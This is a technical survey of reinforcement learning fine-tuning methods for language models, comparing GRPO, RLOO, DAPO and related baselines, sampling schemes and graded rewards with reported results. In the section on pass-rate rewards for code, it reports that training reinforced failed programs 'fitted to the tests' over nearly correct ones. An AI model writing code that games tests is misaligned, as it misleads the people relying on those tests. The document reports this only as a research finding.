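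Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics and found that as accuracy rose, the advantages of correct responses shrank toward zero, while the increasingly rare wrong responses received large negative advantages. This follows from GRPO's formula for the advantage, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SPPO*, write as √((1 − p)/p) for a correct response and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a wrong one. At a success rate of p = 0.95, these are +0.23 and −4.36, so a checker that wrongly rejects a correct response does the most damage on easy prompts.

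Noise is the subject of a second objection, which Wang and colleagues make in *RAGEN-2*. They trained language models as agents that act over several turns, and found that the models' reasoning could drift toward templates that looked varied but hardly depended on the prompt. They blame updates with too little signal. One of their theorems limits the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the length of the expected gradient divided by the typical error of its estimate from G responses:

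SNR(x) ≤ √G · σ(x)/τ(x)

Here σ(x) is the reward spread on prompt x, and τ(x) is the standard deviation of the random error in the reward. The bound is not very informative by itself. It sets no limit if the reward has no random error. Otherwise, σ(x) includes the error, so it is at least τ(x), and the bound never falls below √G. The same proof works if σ(x) is replaced by the spread of the intended rewards alone. This tighter bound falls to zero when the responses' rewards differ only because of random error.

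They also prove that, with the division, the mean squared error of the estimated gradient is at least:

(1/G) · τ(x)²/σ(x)² · E‖s‖²

where E‖s‖² is the average squared length of a score vector. Suppose the random error has a standard deviation of 0.1. On a prompt whose intended rewards have a standard deviation of 1, τ²/σ² is about 0.01. On a prompt whose intended rewards are all equal, it is 1, a hundred times larger. Without the division, the corresponding factor is τ² = 0.01 on both prompts.

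Dividing a prompt's gradient by a fixed number rescales its signal and noise equally, so the prompt's signal-to-noise ratio stays the same. The harm comes from combining prompts in a batch, because prompts whose reward differences are mostly random gain influence relative to the others. This effect is limited for binary rewards, since a group of eight responses that includes both rewards has a standard deviation of at least 0.331, but graded rewards have no such minimum.

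The experiments in *RAGEN-2* give clearer evidence that the spread of rewards matters than that the division should be removed. Wang and colleagues sorted prompts by reward variance, split them into quarters, and trained a separate agent on each quarter to solve Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. From the highest-variance quarter to the lowest, the success rates were 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%. Keeping only the highest-variance prompts in each step raised GRPO's average success rate over four tasks by 3.7 percentage points and Dr. GRPO's by 0.8. On FrozenLake, a navigation task on slippery ice, the benefit of filtering disappeared when 80% to 100% of the movement was random, because the spread then came mostly from luck.

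Without filtering, GRPO averaged 67.5% and Dr. GRPO 55.8%. Nearly all of this gap came from FrozenLake, where GRPO reached 70.9% and Dr. GRPO 23.2%. On the other three tasks they differed by less than a percentage point. FrozenLake is the task where chance affects the reward, so according to the noise argument, Dr. GRPO should have done better there.

### The case for the division

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, interpret the division as an adaptive step size. Gradient methods can safely take larger steps where the objective curves less, because the gradient stays accurate over a longer distance. In their simplified model, the curvature of a prompt's success rate p is at most proportional to p(1 − p), the variance of its reward. The success rate therefore curves little for prompts that the policy almost always or almost never solves, so larger steps are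 safe on those prompts.

This alone would suggest dividing by the variance, but a step also changes p, and the curvature can increase along the way. Ge and colleagues prove that within a distance proportional to σ, the curvature is at most proportional to σ, which supports dividing by σ instead.

From this they derive limits on how slowly training can converge. The limit for GRPO equals the limit for the undivided update multiplied by

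C = 5/2 × (average reward standard deviation over prompts and steps)

The division improves the guarantee when C is below 1, which requires an average standard deviation below 0.4. A single prompt's standard deviation is below 0.4 if its success rate is below 20% or above 80%. In a run with a 7-billion-parameter model, C fell below 1 early and ended at 0.47. A better guarantee does not prove that training is faster, since both formulas are worst-case limits.

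The proof assumes exact gradients, a known variance for each prompt, a single correct response per prompt and a policy much simpler than a neural network. It also assumes that the gradients of different prompts are perpendicular, so that learning one prompt does not affect another. Ge and colleagues measured the gradients during training and found them nearly perpendicular at first but less so later. They also prove a guarantee without this assumption for a variant of GRPO that samples prompts in proportion to their reward spread.

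Their experiments compared GRPO with the undivided rule and, as a control, with division by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which changes the overall step size but not the relative weights of prompts. GRPO, which divides within each prompt, gave the best results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, so a larger overall step does not explain its advantage. The methods were about equal for the first 100 steps. By step 300, GRPO led the undivided rule by about 3 points on easier problems and 7 on harder ones, and the lead then narrowed.

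The ranking was the same for a 7-billion-parameter model in a single run on harder problems. On a training set that the model had mostly solved already, the results of the three rules differed by no more than the variation between seeds. Ge and colleagues expected this, because the division can help only when the prompts the model can still learn from differ in difficulty.

### Direct comparisons of the rules

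Other comparisons show mostly small differences. *SPPO* compares GRPO with RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other responses and does not divide by the standard deviation. RLOO's advantage equals Dr. GRPO's up to a constant factor. On five mathematics benchmarks, GRPO averaged 47.08 and RLOO 46.15 with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With a 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO averaged 57.44 and RLOO 57.02.

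Hou found that Dr. GRPO scored slightly higher than GRPO on GSM8K, reaching 52.9% and 54.4% with two seeds, compared with 52.6% for a single GRPO run. Four variants of the update, including division by the group mean, had two-seed averages between 49.7% and 53.7%. These runs lasted only 80 steps, and Hou considers the differences comparable to the variation between seeds.

The effect of dividing by the standard deviation can also depend on what the reward measures. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to express its uncertainty faithfully, and removing the division raised the average score by 0.06. In *GDPO* (2026), by contrast, removing the division from training on the sum of two rewards left the policy unable to learn the required format.

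Maximum Likelihood RL has stronger results, especially when a user can sample many answers and check them. It matched or beat GRPO in single-attempt accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, using Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters trained for 1,000 steps with 16 responses per prompt. When the 4-billion-parameter models had 4,096 attempts at each of the 30 problems of AIME 2025, the original model and the GRPO-trained model each solved 23 at least once, and the model trained with Maximum Likelihood RL solved 27.

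Maximum Likelihood RL can need longer training to show its benefit. When a 360-million-parameter model trained repeatedly on GSM8K, GRPO and RLOO peaked after about 10 passes through the data. The method overtook them after about 30 passes and continued to improve. This may explain why Hou's 80-step runs showed no clear gain from it.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* suggests that GRPO's extra weight on easy prompts may make a policy's answers less varied, so that it solves fewer problems over many attempts. But RLOO, which gives easy prompts no extra weight, showed a similar decline on GSM8K. Too little weight on hard prompts fits both results better.

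### Gradient noise under the three rules

Extra weight on hard prompts has a cost in noise. In a rough model, the score vectors of a group are equally long and point in unrelated directions. The squared noise of a group's update is then proportional to its mean squared advantage, which is σ² for Dr. GRPO, 1 for GRPO and (G − k)/k for Maximum Likelihood RL. In a batch with equal numbers of groups with one and four correct responses out of eight, the groups with one correct response contribute:

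| | Dr. GRPO | GRPO | Maximum Likelihood RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the total multiplier | 30% | 40% | 64% |
| Share of the squared noise | 30% | 50% | 88% |

The developers of Maximum Likelihood RL measured the noise for all three kinds of update, with RLOO representing the undivided one. The rules have different objectives and produce gradients of different sizes, so comparing the raw variance would be misleading. They divided it by the squared length of the average gradient:

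relative noise = (total variance of the gradient estimate) / ‖average gradient‖²

The experiments covered image classification on ImageNet, finding paths through mazes, and GSM8K. They used 64 gradient estimates from different samples for each number of responses per prompt. The relative noise of Maximum Likelihood RL fell as the number of responses grew, following the same general trend as GRPO and RLOO.

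In tests of Maximum Likelihood RL with 4 to 128 responses per prompt, subtracting the baseline lowered the variance on mazes, GSM8K and a larger set of mathematics problems. The reduction was largest with few responses and nearly vanished with many. Standard theory does not guarantee a reduction, because the method divides by the number of correct responses, which is random.

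## Choosing prompts, group sizes and baselines to reduce gradient noise

Sampling responses takes up much of the time in reinforcement learning fine-tuning, so training takes less compute if the same number of responses gives a more accurate update. Without changing the reward, a trainer can reduce gradient noise by choosing which prompts to use, how many responses to sample for each, and which baseline to subtract. When the total number of responses is fixed, these choices limit each other. A batch of 512 responses can cover 512 prompts once or 32 prompts 16 times, and GRPO's baseline requires several responses to the same prompt, which reduces the number of prompts the batch can cover.

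### Dynamic sampling

A unanimous group takes up space in the batch but adds nothing to GRPO's update. *DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, replaces such groups through a procedure called dynamic sampling:

1. Sample 16 responses to each prompt in a batch and score them.
2. Discard every unanimous group and put the others in a buffer.
3. If the buffer holds fewer than 512 groups, draw more prompts and repeat.
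4. Compute GRPO's advantages for the groups in the buffer and update the policy.

The number of discarded responses depends on the prompts. Bay and Yearick calculate that 32% of groups of 16 would be unanimous on Big-Math. Getting 512 groups that aren't unanimous would then take about 753 groups, and the trainer would discard about 3,900 of 12,000 responses. The discarded share usually grows during training, because the policy learns to solve more of the prompts on every attempt.

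Dynamic sampling leaves the expected direction of the update unchanged. Unanimous groups contribute zero gradient, so replacing them raises the expected contribution of every prompt by the same factor, 1.47 in this example. It reduces noise per step because 512 groups contribute instead of about 348. Plain GRPO with a batch of 753 prompts would produce much the same update from the same number of responses.

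DAPO trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, adding its techniques one at a time. Dynamic sampling, added last, raised the AIME 2024 score from 42% to 50%, or about two and a half more of the 30 problems. DAPO argues that the extra sampling need not slow training much, because many systems already wait for the longest responses in each step.

Other results are less favorable. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, DAPO raised the success rate on hard prompts fastest but sampled 3.5 times as many responses. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling with groups of eight raised the value of the training objective but not accuracy. The paper suggests that the filter may remove all the correct responses to a prompt and leave only wrong ones, but DAPO's rule keeps or discards whole groups, so it cannot do this.

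*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that dynamic sampling drops the hardest prompts and so concentrates training on those of medium difficulty. If the policy solves a prompt 1% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 contain no correct response, and DAPO discards them. This loses no signal, since plain GRPO would learn nothing from these groups either, but the policy needs more responses per prompt to learn from such prompts, about 300 for a 95% chance of at least one success. *Reinforce-Ada* therefore varies the number of responses with the prompt. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps dynamic sampling and enlarges the advantages of the rare correct responses to hard prompts, which cannot help when the policy finds none.

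### Predicting useful prompts before sampling

Dynamic sampling can identify a useless group only after generating its responses. *Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) instead trains a second, smaller language model to predict a prompt's reward spread from its text. For each place in the batch, this selector scores eight randomly drawn prompts, and the trainer takes the one with the highest predicted spread. One time in five, the trainer instead picks one of the eight at random, so that the selector also trains on prompts it would have rejected. The policy then writes 16 responses to the chosen prompt, and the selector trains on the standard deviation of their rewards.

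The selector had 0.6 billion parameters and occupied one of the eight GPUs, so the policy trained on batches an eighth smaller than in plain GRPO. On OpenMathReasoning, a dataset of more than 3 million problems, the method improved all five policies:

| Policy | Accuracy with GRPO | Accuracy with Goldilocks | Reduction in steps to reach GRPO's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 16.0% | 20.0% | 64% |
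| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 44.6% | 28% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.0% | 56.7% | 42% |
| Phi-4-mini (4B) | 40.1% | 44.3% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.3% | 52.6% | 49% |

The gain is larger than the variation between runs. With four seeds, Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 40.3% with GRPO (standard deviation 0.6 points) and 44.5% with Goldilocks (standard deviation 0.3 points).

Mahrooghi and colleagues also compared Goldilocks with Prompt Curriculum Learning, which selects prompts whose predicted success rate is near a target value. Prompt Curriculum Learning did worse than plain GRPO on four of the five policies. One possible reason is that a predictor that cannot tell whether a problem is very easy or very hard will predict a success rate near 0.5, which makes the problem look ideal even though its reward spread is likely close to zero. With Qwen2.5-7B, Prompt Curriculum Learning kept the average reward closer to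 0.5, but Goldilocks produced fewer unanimous groups.

On Polaris, a smaller dataset of about 50,000 problems, the gains over GRPO ranged from 0.3 to 4.5 points. Training repeats each problem more often there, so a trainer can estimate a problem's difficulty from earlier results on it. MoPPS, which does this, reached 38.9% with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 36.0% for Goldilocks. All these experiments used mathematics problems and policies of at most 7 billion parameters.

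The objection about hard prompts applies more strongly to Goldilocks than to DAPO. A prompt with a 2% success rate has a spread of only 0.14, so the selector will usually choose a prompt of middling difficulty instead, and the hard prompt enters training mainly through random picks. Unlike dynamic sampling, this changes how much each prompt counts in the objective. The selector can still choose a hard prompt later, once the policy begins to solve similar ones and the predicted spread rises.

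### Allocating responses in two stages

A few responses to a prompt can also show whether to sample more. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a method called Pilot-Commit. In a typical setting, the policy first writes 16 responses to each of 384 prompts. The trainer keeps prompts with a success rate between 12.5% and 75%, and the policy writes 48 more responses to each of 128 of them. The update uses all 64 responses to each of these 128 prompts.

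A step requires 384 × 16 + 128 × 48 = 12,288 responses. GRPO with 64 responses to each of 128 prompts requires 8,192. Kim and colleagues ran DAPO with 64 responses to each of the 384 prompts, or 24,576 in total. This fixed oversampling can produce more mixed groups than the batch needs, so their results may overstate how many responses DAPO would generate if it stopped when the batch was full.

They measured how many responses each method needed to reach the same average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks:

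| Policy size | Responses per trained prompt | Pilot-Commit | GRPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 128 | 10.57 million | 15.97 million | 42.02 million |
| 4 billion | 64 | 1.66 million | 2.50 million | not reached |
| 8 billion | 64 | 1.04 million | 1.56 million | 2.70 million |
| 14 billion | 64 | 2.15 million | 4.10 million | 4.92 million |

With only 16 responses per trained prompt, Pilot-Commit's advantage over GRPO shrank. GRPO needed 1.3 to 1.4 times as many responses as Pilot-Commit at 4 and 8 billion parameters, and about the same number at the other two sizes. The pilot stage used half of the 16 responses, so skipping a prompt saved fewer responses.

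Methods can rank differently by training time than by number of responses. On 64 GPUs, a step with the 14-billion-parameter policy took 248 seconds with GRPO, 299 with Pilot-Commit and 453 with DAPO. Over the number of steps each method needed, this comes to about 34 hours for GRPO, 15 for Pilot-Commit and 25 for DAPO. DAPO used more responses than GRPO but took less total time, which supports its developers' argument that sampling time grows more slowly than the number of responses.

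Pilot-Commit filters out hard prompts more often than DAPO does. To pass, a prompt with a 5% success rate needs at least two correct responses among the 16 in the pilot, which happens 19% of the time. DAPO with 64 responses would keep it 96% of the time. When the prompt does pass, its pilot success rate is at least 12.5%, which overstates the policy's true rate of 5%.

Kim and colleagues defer these prompts to the next pass through the data and permanently remove only prompts whose pilot responses are all correct. In a test with GRPO, 81.2% of the prompts fully solved in the second pass were still fully solved in the third. A lower threshold of 12.5% gave slightly higher accuracy than a looser one of 0 or a stricter one of 37.5%, so moderate filtering of hard prompts worked best of the three.

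### How many responses per prompt

Bay and Yearick derive a rule for the size of a GRPO group. They use the one-logit model, in which a group's update equals its standard deviation. Averaged over random groups, this is smaller than its value for a very large group, √(p(1 − p)), because k varies by chance and the square-root function curves downward. The fraction of the large-group update that a group of size G achieves is approximately:

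φ ≈ 1 − 1/(8Gp(1 − p))

To bring this fraction to 1 − ε, the group needs about G = 1/(8εp(1 − p)) responses. For 95%, this gives 10 responses at p = 0.5 and 53 at p = 0.05. The approximation is too low for hard and easy prompts, where unanimous groups are common, so Bay and Yearick also calculated the exact sizes:

| Success rate | For 90% of the large-group update | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
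| 0.5 | 7 | 11 | 51 |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 9 | 14 | 61 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 22 | 36 | 144 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 42 | 69 | 273 |

The usual group of eight responses achieves 93% when the success rate p is 0.5, but only 54% when p is 0.05. The fraction depends on difficulty because the method divides by the standard deviation. Without that division, the fraction is (G − 1)/G at every success rate, so a group of G = 20 responses achieves 95%.

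Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They prove that for a fixed number of responses and a given baseline, gradient noise is lowest with one response per prompt. Let N be the total number of responses and m the number per prompt. Let V_w be the variance of the gradient among responses to the same prompt, and V_b the variance between the average gradients of different prompts. The average over one prompt's responses has variance V_b + V_w/m. Averaging over N/m prompts divides this by N/m:

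noise = (V_w + m · V_b)/N

When the total number of responses N is fixed, using more responses per prompt means using fewer prompts, so the noise from the choice of prompts grows. Choi and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model by comparing one response per prompt with eight at the same N. Eight responses per prompt gave higher variance at every checkpoint, and the gap was larger when the prompts came from several domains.

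Bay and Yearick study how large a group must be for GRPO's average update on one prompt to approach its large-group value when the mean and standard deviation are computed from the group itself. Their rule does not set a total budget or measure noise. Choi and colleagues instead study how to spread a fixed budget over prompts when an accurate baseline is already available. In their test, the baselines came from eight additional responses per prompt that did not count toward the budget. Plain GRPO cannot use one response per prompt, because the group mean would equal that response's reward and the advantage would always be zero.

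A numerical example connects the two. Suppose V_w is 9 and V_b is 1. If the baseline is the average reward of the other m − 1 responses, its own error increases the within-prompt noise by a factor of roughly m/(m − 1). The noise, multiplied by N, is then:

| Responses per prompt | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate baseline from elsewhere | 10 | 11 | 13 | 17 | 25 |
| Baseline from the other responses | not possible | 20 | 16 | 18.3 | 25.6 |

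In this example, four responses per prompt are best when the baseline has to come from the group. The best number is lower if prompts differ more from one another, and it falls to one if an accurate baseline is available without extra computation. The remaining methods are meant to make the baseline accurate without many responses per prompt.

### Leave-one-out baselines

The expected update of REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) is exactly the policy gradient, because each response's baseline bᵢ is the average reward of the others. Subtracting the group mean gives the same advantages up to a constant factor, since the rewards in the group add up to rᵢ + (G − 1)bᵢ:

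rᵢ − mean(r) = rᵢ − [rᵢ + (G − 1)bᵢ]/G = (G − 1)/G × (rᵢ − bᵢ)

When one response out of eight is correct, RLOO gives it an advantage of +1 and each wrong response an advantage of −1/7. These advantages are 8/7 times those of Dr. GRPO. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), apart from GRPO's division by the standard deviation, GRPO and RLOO differ in practice mainly in clipping and in how they apply the KL penalty.

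In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) applied RLOO to language models trained on human preferences. RLOO outperformed PPO with every model they tried on both datasets, one for summarization and one for helpful and harmless dialogue. Even a plain policy gradient with a learned baseline beat PPO's win rate by 3.2% to 20.3%.

They attribute this to the strong starting point that pretraining provides. A pretrained policy puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each position, so they expect its gradients to be less noisy than those of a randomly initialized policy. PPO has a setting that reduces noise but adds some bias, and in their tests the reward fell steadily as they moved it toward lower noise. Avoiding bias mattered more than reducing noise in these experiments, which is a reason to prefer baselines that don't change the expected update.

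### Shrinkage baselines

With few responses per prompt, the leave-one-out average is a poor estimate of the success rate. If three other responses are all wrong, the estimate is 0, even for a prompt that the policy solves 40% of the time. Zeng and colleagues reduce this error by pulling each prompt's average toward the average of the other prompts in the batch:

b = (1 − λ) × (average of the prompt's other responses) + λ × (average of the other prompts)

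The best λ depends on two variances. Let v be the average variance of the rewards within a prompt, divided by m − 1, which measures the error of the prompt's own average. Let s be the variance of the true success rates across prompts. For n prompts:

λ = (n − 1)/n × v/(v + s)

If the prompts' own averages are unreliable, λ is large. If the prompts differ widely in difficulty, λ is small.

As an example, take 64 prompts with four responses each and an overall success rate of 0.5. Suppose the success rates have a variance of s = 0.10 across prompts, which makes the average variance within a prompt 0.15. Then v = 0.15/3 = 0.05 and λ = 63/64 × 0.05/0.15, or about 0.33. For a prompt with one correct response out of four, the advantages are:

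| | Leave-one-out baseline | Advantage | Shrinkage baseline | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct response | 0 | +1 | 0.16 | +0.84 |
| Each wrong response | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0.39 | −0.39 |

Unanimous groups now contribute too. If all four responses are wrong, the baseline is 0.16 and each response gets an advantage of −0.16. The update remains unbiased because, for each response, the trainer computes both averages and λ without using that response.

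The baseline's mean squared error falls from 0.05 to about 0.033 in this example. Adding the variance of the rewards gives an average squared advantage of 0.183 instead of 0.20, so the noise falls by about 8%. Zeng and colleagues measured larger reductions relative to RLOO in four training runs: 11.2%, 17.4%, 31.6% and 67.1%. By the squared-advantage measure, a perfect baseline would lower RLOO's noise by only 1/m, which is 25% with four responses per prompt and 50% with two. The 67.1% reduction therefore probably has other causes too, such as differences between the policies the separate runs had produced by the time of measurement.

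The shrinkage baseline improved accuracy over RLOO by 2.3% to 5.5% in relative terms on mathematics benchmarks and by 4.8% to 15.2% on logic puzzles. A test with five seeds per setting gives a more cautious estimate. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, the shrinkage baseline reached 55.2%, 57.3% and 58.9% with two, four and eight responses per prompt, while the best of five other baselines reached 54.8%, 56.5% and 58.3%. The method needs no extra responses and almost no extra computation.

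### Baselines from the policy's internal states

A policy's internal computations contain information about how likely it is to solve a prompt. POISE, a method by Choi and colleagues, uses a linear regression to predict the success rate from the policy's hidden states (the vectors the network computes for each token) and its uncertainty about its next tokens. The policy has already computed these values while writing the response, so the prediction takes very little extra compute. PPO's separate network, by contrast, roughly doubles memory use and the compute needed for optimization.

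Using a response's hidden states to set its own baseline would bias the update. If the states indicate that the response is correct, the baseline rises and the advantage shrinks, so training reinforces the response less than it should. POISE therefore samples two independent responses per prompt and uses a regression to predict each one's baseline from the other's hidden states, which keeps the update unbiased. The trainer fits the regression to recent responses and updates it only after computing the current batch's baselines.

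An experiment with Qwen3-4B on mathematics shows how much this construction matters:

| Source of the baseline | Responses per prompt | Average over seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No training | | 25.8 |
| Hidden states of the same response | 1 | 40.7 |
| Hidden states of the prompt only | 1 | 47.5 |
| PPO's separate network | 1 | 49.3 |
| Hidden states of the other response | 2 | 50.1 |

In longer training on six kinds of reasoning task, Choi and colleagues gave each method the same amount of computation and averaged the results over 17 benchmarks. With Qwen3-4B, POISE scored 58.1, DAPO with eight responses per prompt scored 56.8, and RLOO with two responses scored 56.4. With a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, POISE scored 49.9, DAPO 48.0 and RLOO 48.3. RLOO's leave-one-out baseline is very noisy with only two responses, yet RLOO scored about the same as DAPO, which fits the proof that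 covering more prompts reduces noise. POISE and RLOO both sampled two responses per prompt, so the difference between their scores measures the value of POISE's better baseline.

### Variance-aware baselines

The success rate is the best baseline only if all responses have score vectors of the same length. In general, a response adds noise in proportion to ‖s‖²(r − b)², where s is its score vector. Setting the derivative of the average with respect to b to zero gives the baseline with the least noise:

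b = E[‖s‖² r] / E[‖s‖²]

This baseline is an average reward that weights each response by the squared length of its score vector. *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Sheng and Zheng, 2025) estimates it from the other responses in the group and includes the KL penalty in the reward. Suppose three other responses have rewards 1, 0 and 0 and squared lengths 4, 1 and 1. The ordinary leave-one-out baseline is 1/3, and the weighted one is 4/6, or 2/3. As with the ordinary baseline, leaving out the response itself keeps the update unbiased. The trainer also needs the length of every response's score vector, which ordinary training does not compute separately.

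Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for up to 285 steps and measured the noise of each method relative to its squared signal:

| Method | Relative noise (× 10⁴) | AMC23 | GSM8K | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 1.67 | 47.5% | 83.9% | 70.6% | 23.8% |
| GRPO | 1.43 | 52.5% | 85.6% | 70.2% | 23.1% |
| Variance-aware baseline | 1.34 | 55.0% | 85.9% | 71.8% | 25.7% |

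The relative noise was 20% lower than with RLOO and 6% lower than with GRPO. The accuracy gains over GRPO ranged from 0.3 to 2.7 points. The 2.5-point lead on AMC23 amounts to one problem, since that benchmark has only 40.

The same researchers also used a smaller learning rate when they measured more noise in the gradient. Together with the variance-aware baseline, this raised accuracy to 87.2% on GSM8K and 72.2% on MATH-500 but lowered it to 24.6% on OlympiadBench.

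## Graded rewards and partial credit

Better sampling and better baselines cannot rank responses that all earn the same reward, but a graded reward can. Suppose a policy writes eight programs for a problem with ten tests, and none of them passes all ten. A binary reward gives each program 0, so every advantage is zero. If the reward is instead the pass rate, the share of tests a program passes, the group has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.23:

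| Tests passed out of 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage, binary reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage, pass-rate reward | −1.31 | −0.87 | −0.44 | −0.44 | 0 | +0.44 | +0.44 | +2.18 |

Whether this helps depends on what the differences in score reflect. The program that passes eight tests may use brute force and run out of time on the two largest inputs, while the one that passes two may have the right algorithm and a single indexing mistake. In that case, the update reinforces brute force and makes the program that needs only a small fix less likely.

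### Pass rates in code training

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared the two rewards with everything else held constant. They trained three models on 3,521 programming problems and tested them on 403 others. Each of the 768 steps used 64 problems with 16 programs per problem, and each batch served for only one update, so clipping played no part. The results are the percentages of test problems solved:

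| Model and algorithm | One attempt, binary | One attempt, pass rate | 16 attempts, binary | 16 attempts, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

With 16 attempts, the binary reward led by a small margin, about seven to nine problems, in all four comparisons.

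With GRPO on the DeepSeek model, the pass-rate reward was clearly ahead early in training but then lost its lead. With RLOO the early lead was much weaker, perhaps because RLOO does not divide by the standard deviation, which in GRPO enlarges small differences between failed programs. By the end, the two GRPO policies could solve nearly the same training problems. Both solved 2,650, neither solved 774, and they differed on only 97.

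Li and colleagues also tried two variants on this model. Giving harder tests more weight led to 40.4% with one attempt and 55.3% with 16. Using the pass rate for the first 256 steps and the binary reward afterwards led to 40.6% and 57.8%, about the same as using the binary reward throughout.

*Beyond Binary* (2026) reports a similar result. A policy trained with the test pass rate as its only reward did worse than one trained with GRPO and an outcome reward, especially on harder benchmarks. Weighting the tests by difficulty did not solve the problem.

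### Why the extra spread taught so little

A lack of spread does not explain these results. In the groups with any difference in reward, Li and colleagues found three or more distinct pass rates 77.5% of the time. They therefore examined the direction of the update. They chose 392 problems for which all 16 programs had failed, and obtained a correct solution y* to each from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Then they made one small GRPO update from the failed programs and measured its effect on the correct solution:

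Δ = log π′(y* | x) − log π(y* | x)

Here π is the policy before the update and π′ the policy after it. Δ is positive if the update makes the correct solution more likely. With pass-rate rewards, Δ stayed close to zero. It was noticeably higher when the researchers added a rewritten copy of the correct solution to the group. In many groups, some failed programs raised the probability of the correct solution and others lowered it, so their effects largely canceled.

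DeepSeek-R1 also sorted the failed programs into those close to the correct solution and those on a wrong track, such as brute force or code fitted to the tests. Both kinds appeared in 318 problems. In 36.5% of these, the best wrong-track program had a higher pass rate than the best nearly correct one. One wrong-track program passed 84% of its tests before it ran out of time. In 57.4% of all 392 problems, GRPO reinforced at least one wrong-track program while discouraging at least one nearly correct one.

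These figures may overstate the conflict. The judge compared each program with a single reference solution, so it could have classified an unfinished program as on the wrong track because it used a different but valid algorithm. Δ also follows only one solution, written by another model.

Partial credit can work better when it goes along with success. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prism-GRPO*, trained robot policies with the reward

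R = success + λq

where success is 0 or 1, and q is a score between 0 and 1 for how cleanly the robot moves, such as whether it avoids hitting other objects. With λ = 0.2, every success outranks every failure. Let g_s be the gradient of the expected success and g_q that of the expected quality. A small step in the direction g_s + λg_q changes the success rate in proportion to

‖g_s‖² + λ⟨g_s, g_q⟩

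The step therefore raises the success rate unless the two gradients oppose each other strongly enough. Deng and colleagues assume they do not oppose each other, because measuring this in a full model would be difficult. Δ measures a similar inner product for code when updates are small, and it was close to zero.

On four simulated tasks, the robot policies needed 22% to 56% fewer trials to match the best success rate reached with the binary reward. Results became less reliable at λ = 1 and λ = 2, where a clean failure can score as high as a success or higher.

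### Rewards with several parts

For mathematics, Sahoo (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid*, compared three kinds of reward by training Qwen3-4B on GSM8K for 200 steps. The hard reward gives 1 for the exact answer, plus a small bonus for the required tags, with a maximum total of 1. The continuous reward combines four scores:

- how close the answer is to the correct number
- how probable the model finds its own text
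- surface signs of reasoning, such as length and mathematical symbols
- whether the reasoning agrees with the final answer

Two hybrids shifted gradually from one reward to the other between steps 50 and 150.

| Reward | Accuracy | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 40% | 0.862 |
| Continuous | 28% | 0.911 |
| Hybrid, continuous to hard | 33% | 0.755 |
| Hybrid, hard to continuous | 33% | 0.904 |

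Sahoo claims in the abstract that the hybrids are more stable than either pure reward, but both hybrids were less stable than the continuous reward. The stability measure is 1/(1 + reward variance), so a high value can also mean that the rewards hardly differ.

The accuracy results are also weak evidence. They come from one seed and 100 test problems, and the 12-point gap between the hard and continuous rewards has a standard error of about 6.6 points, so it could be due to chance.

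The score for numerical closeness has a more basic problem, because one of its terms can favor a flawed method over a correct one. That term is e^(−ε), where ε is the relative error of the answer. In the divisibility problem, whose answer is 24, a response that forgets to subtract the numbers counted twice gives 28 and scores 0.85 on this term. A response that uses the right method but makes an arithmetic slip and gives 14 scores 0.66.

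Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *SEVA*, report a case in which a graded reward did much better. SEVA is a 3-billion-parameter model that checks whether a source supports a claim. Its output contains a label, quoted evidence, reasoning steps, a confidence value and, where the source does not support the claim, a diagnosis of the error. The binary reward depends only on whether the label is right, while the process reward scores each part:

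R = 0.10 × format + 0.30 × evidence + 0.30 × reasoning + 0.15 × label + 0.15 × diagnosis + confidence term

The confidence term adds at most 0.15 for a right label and subtracts at most 0.10 for a wrong one. After supervised fine-tuning, the model had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 64.9 on the ClearFacts benchmark. GRPO with the process reward raised it to 69.0, while GRPO with the binary reward left it below 65.

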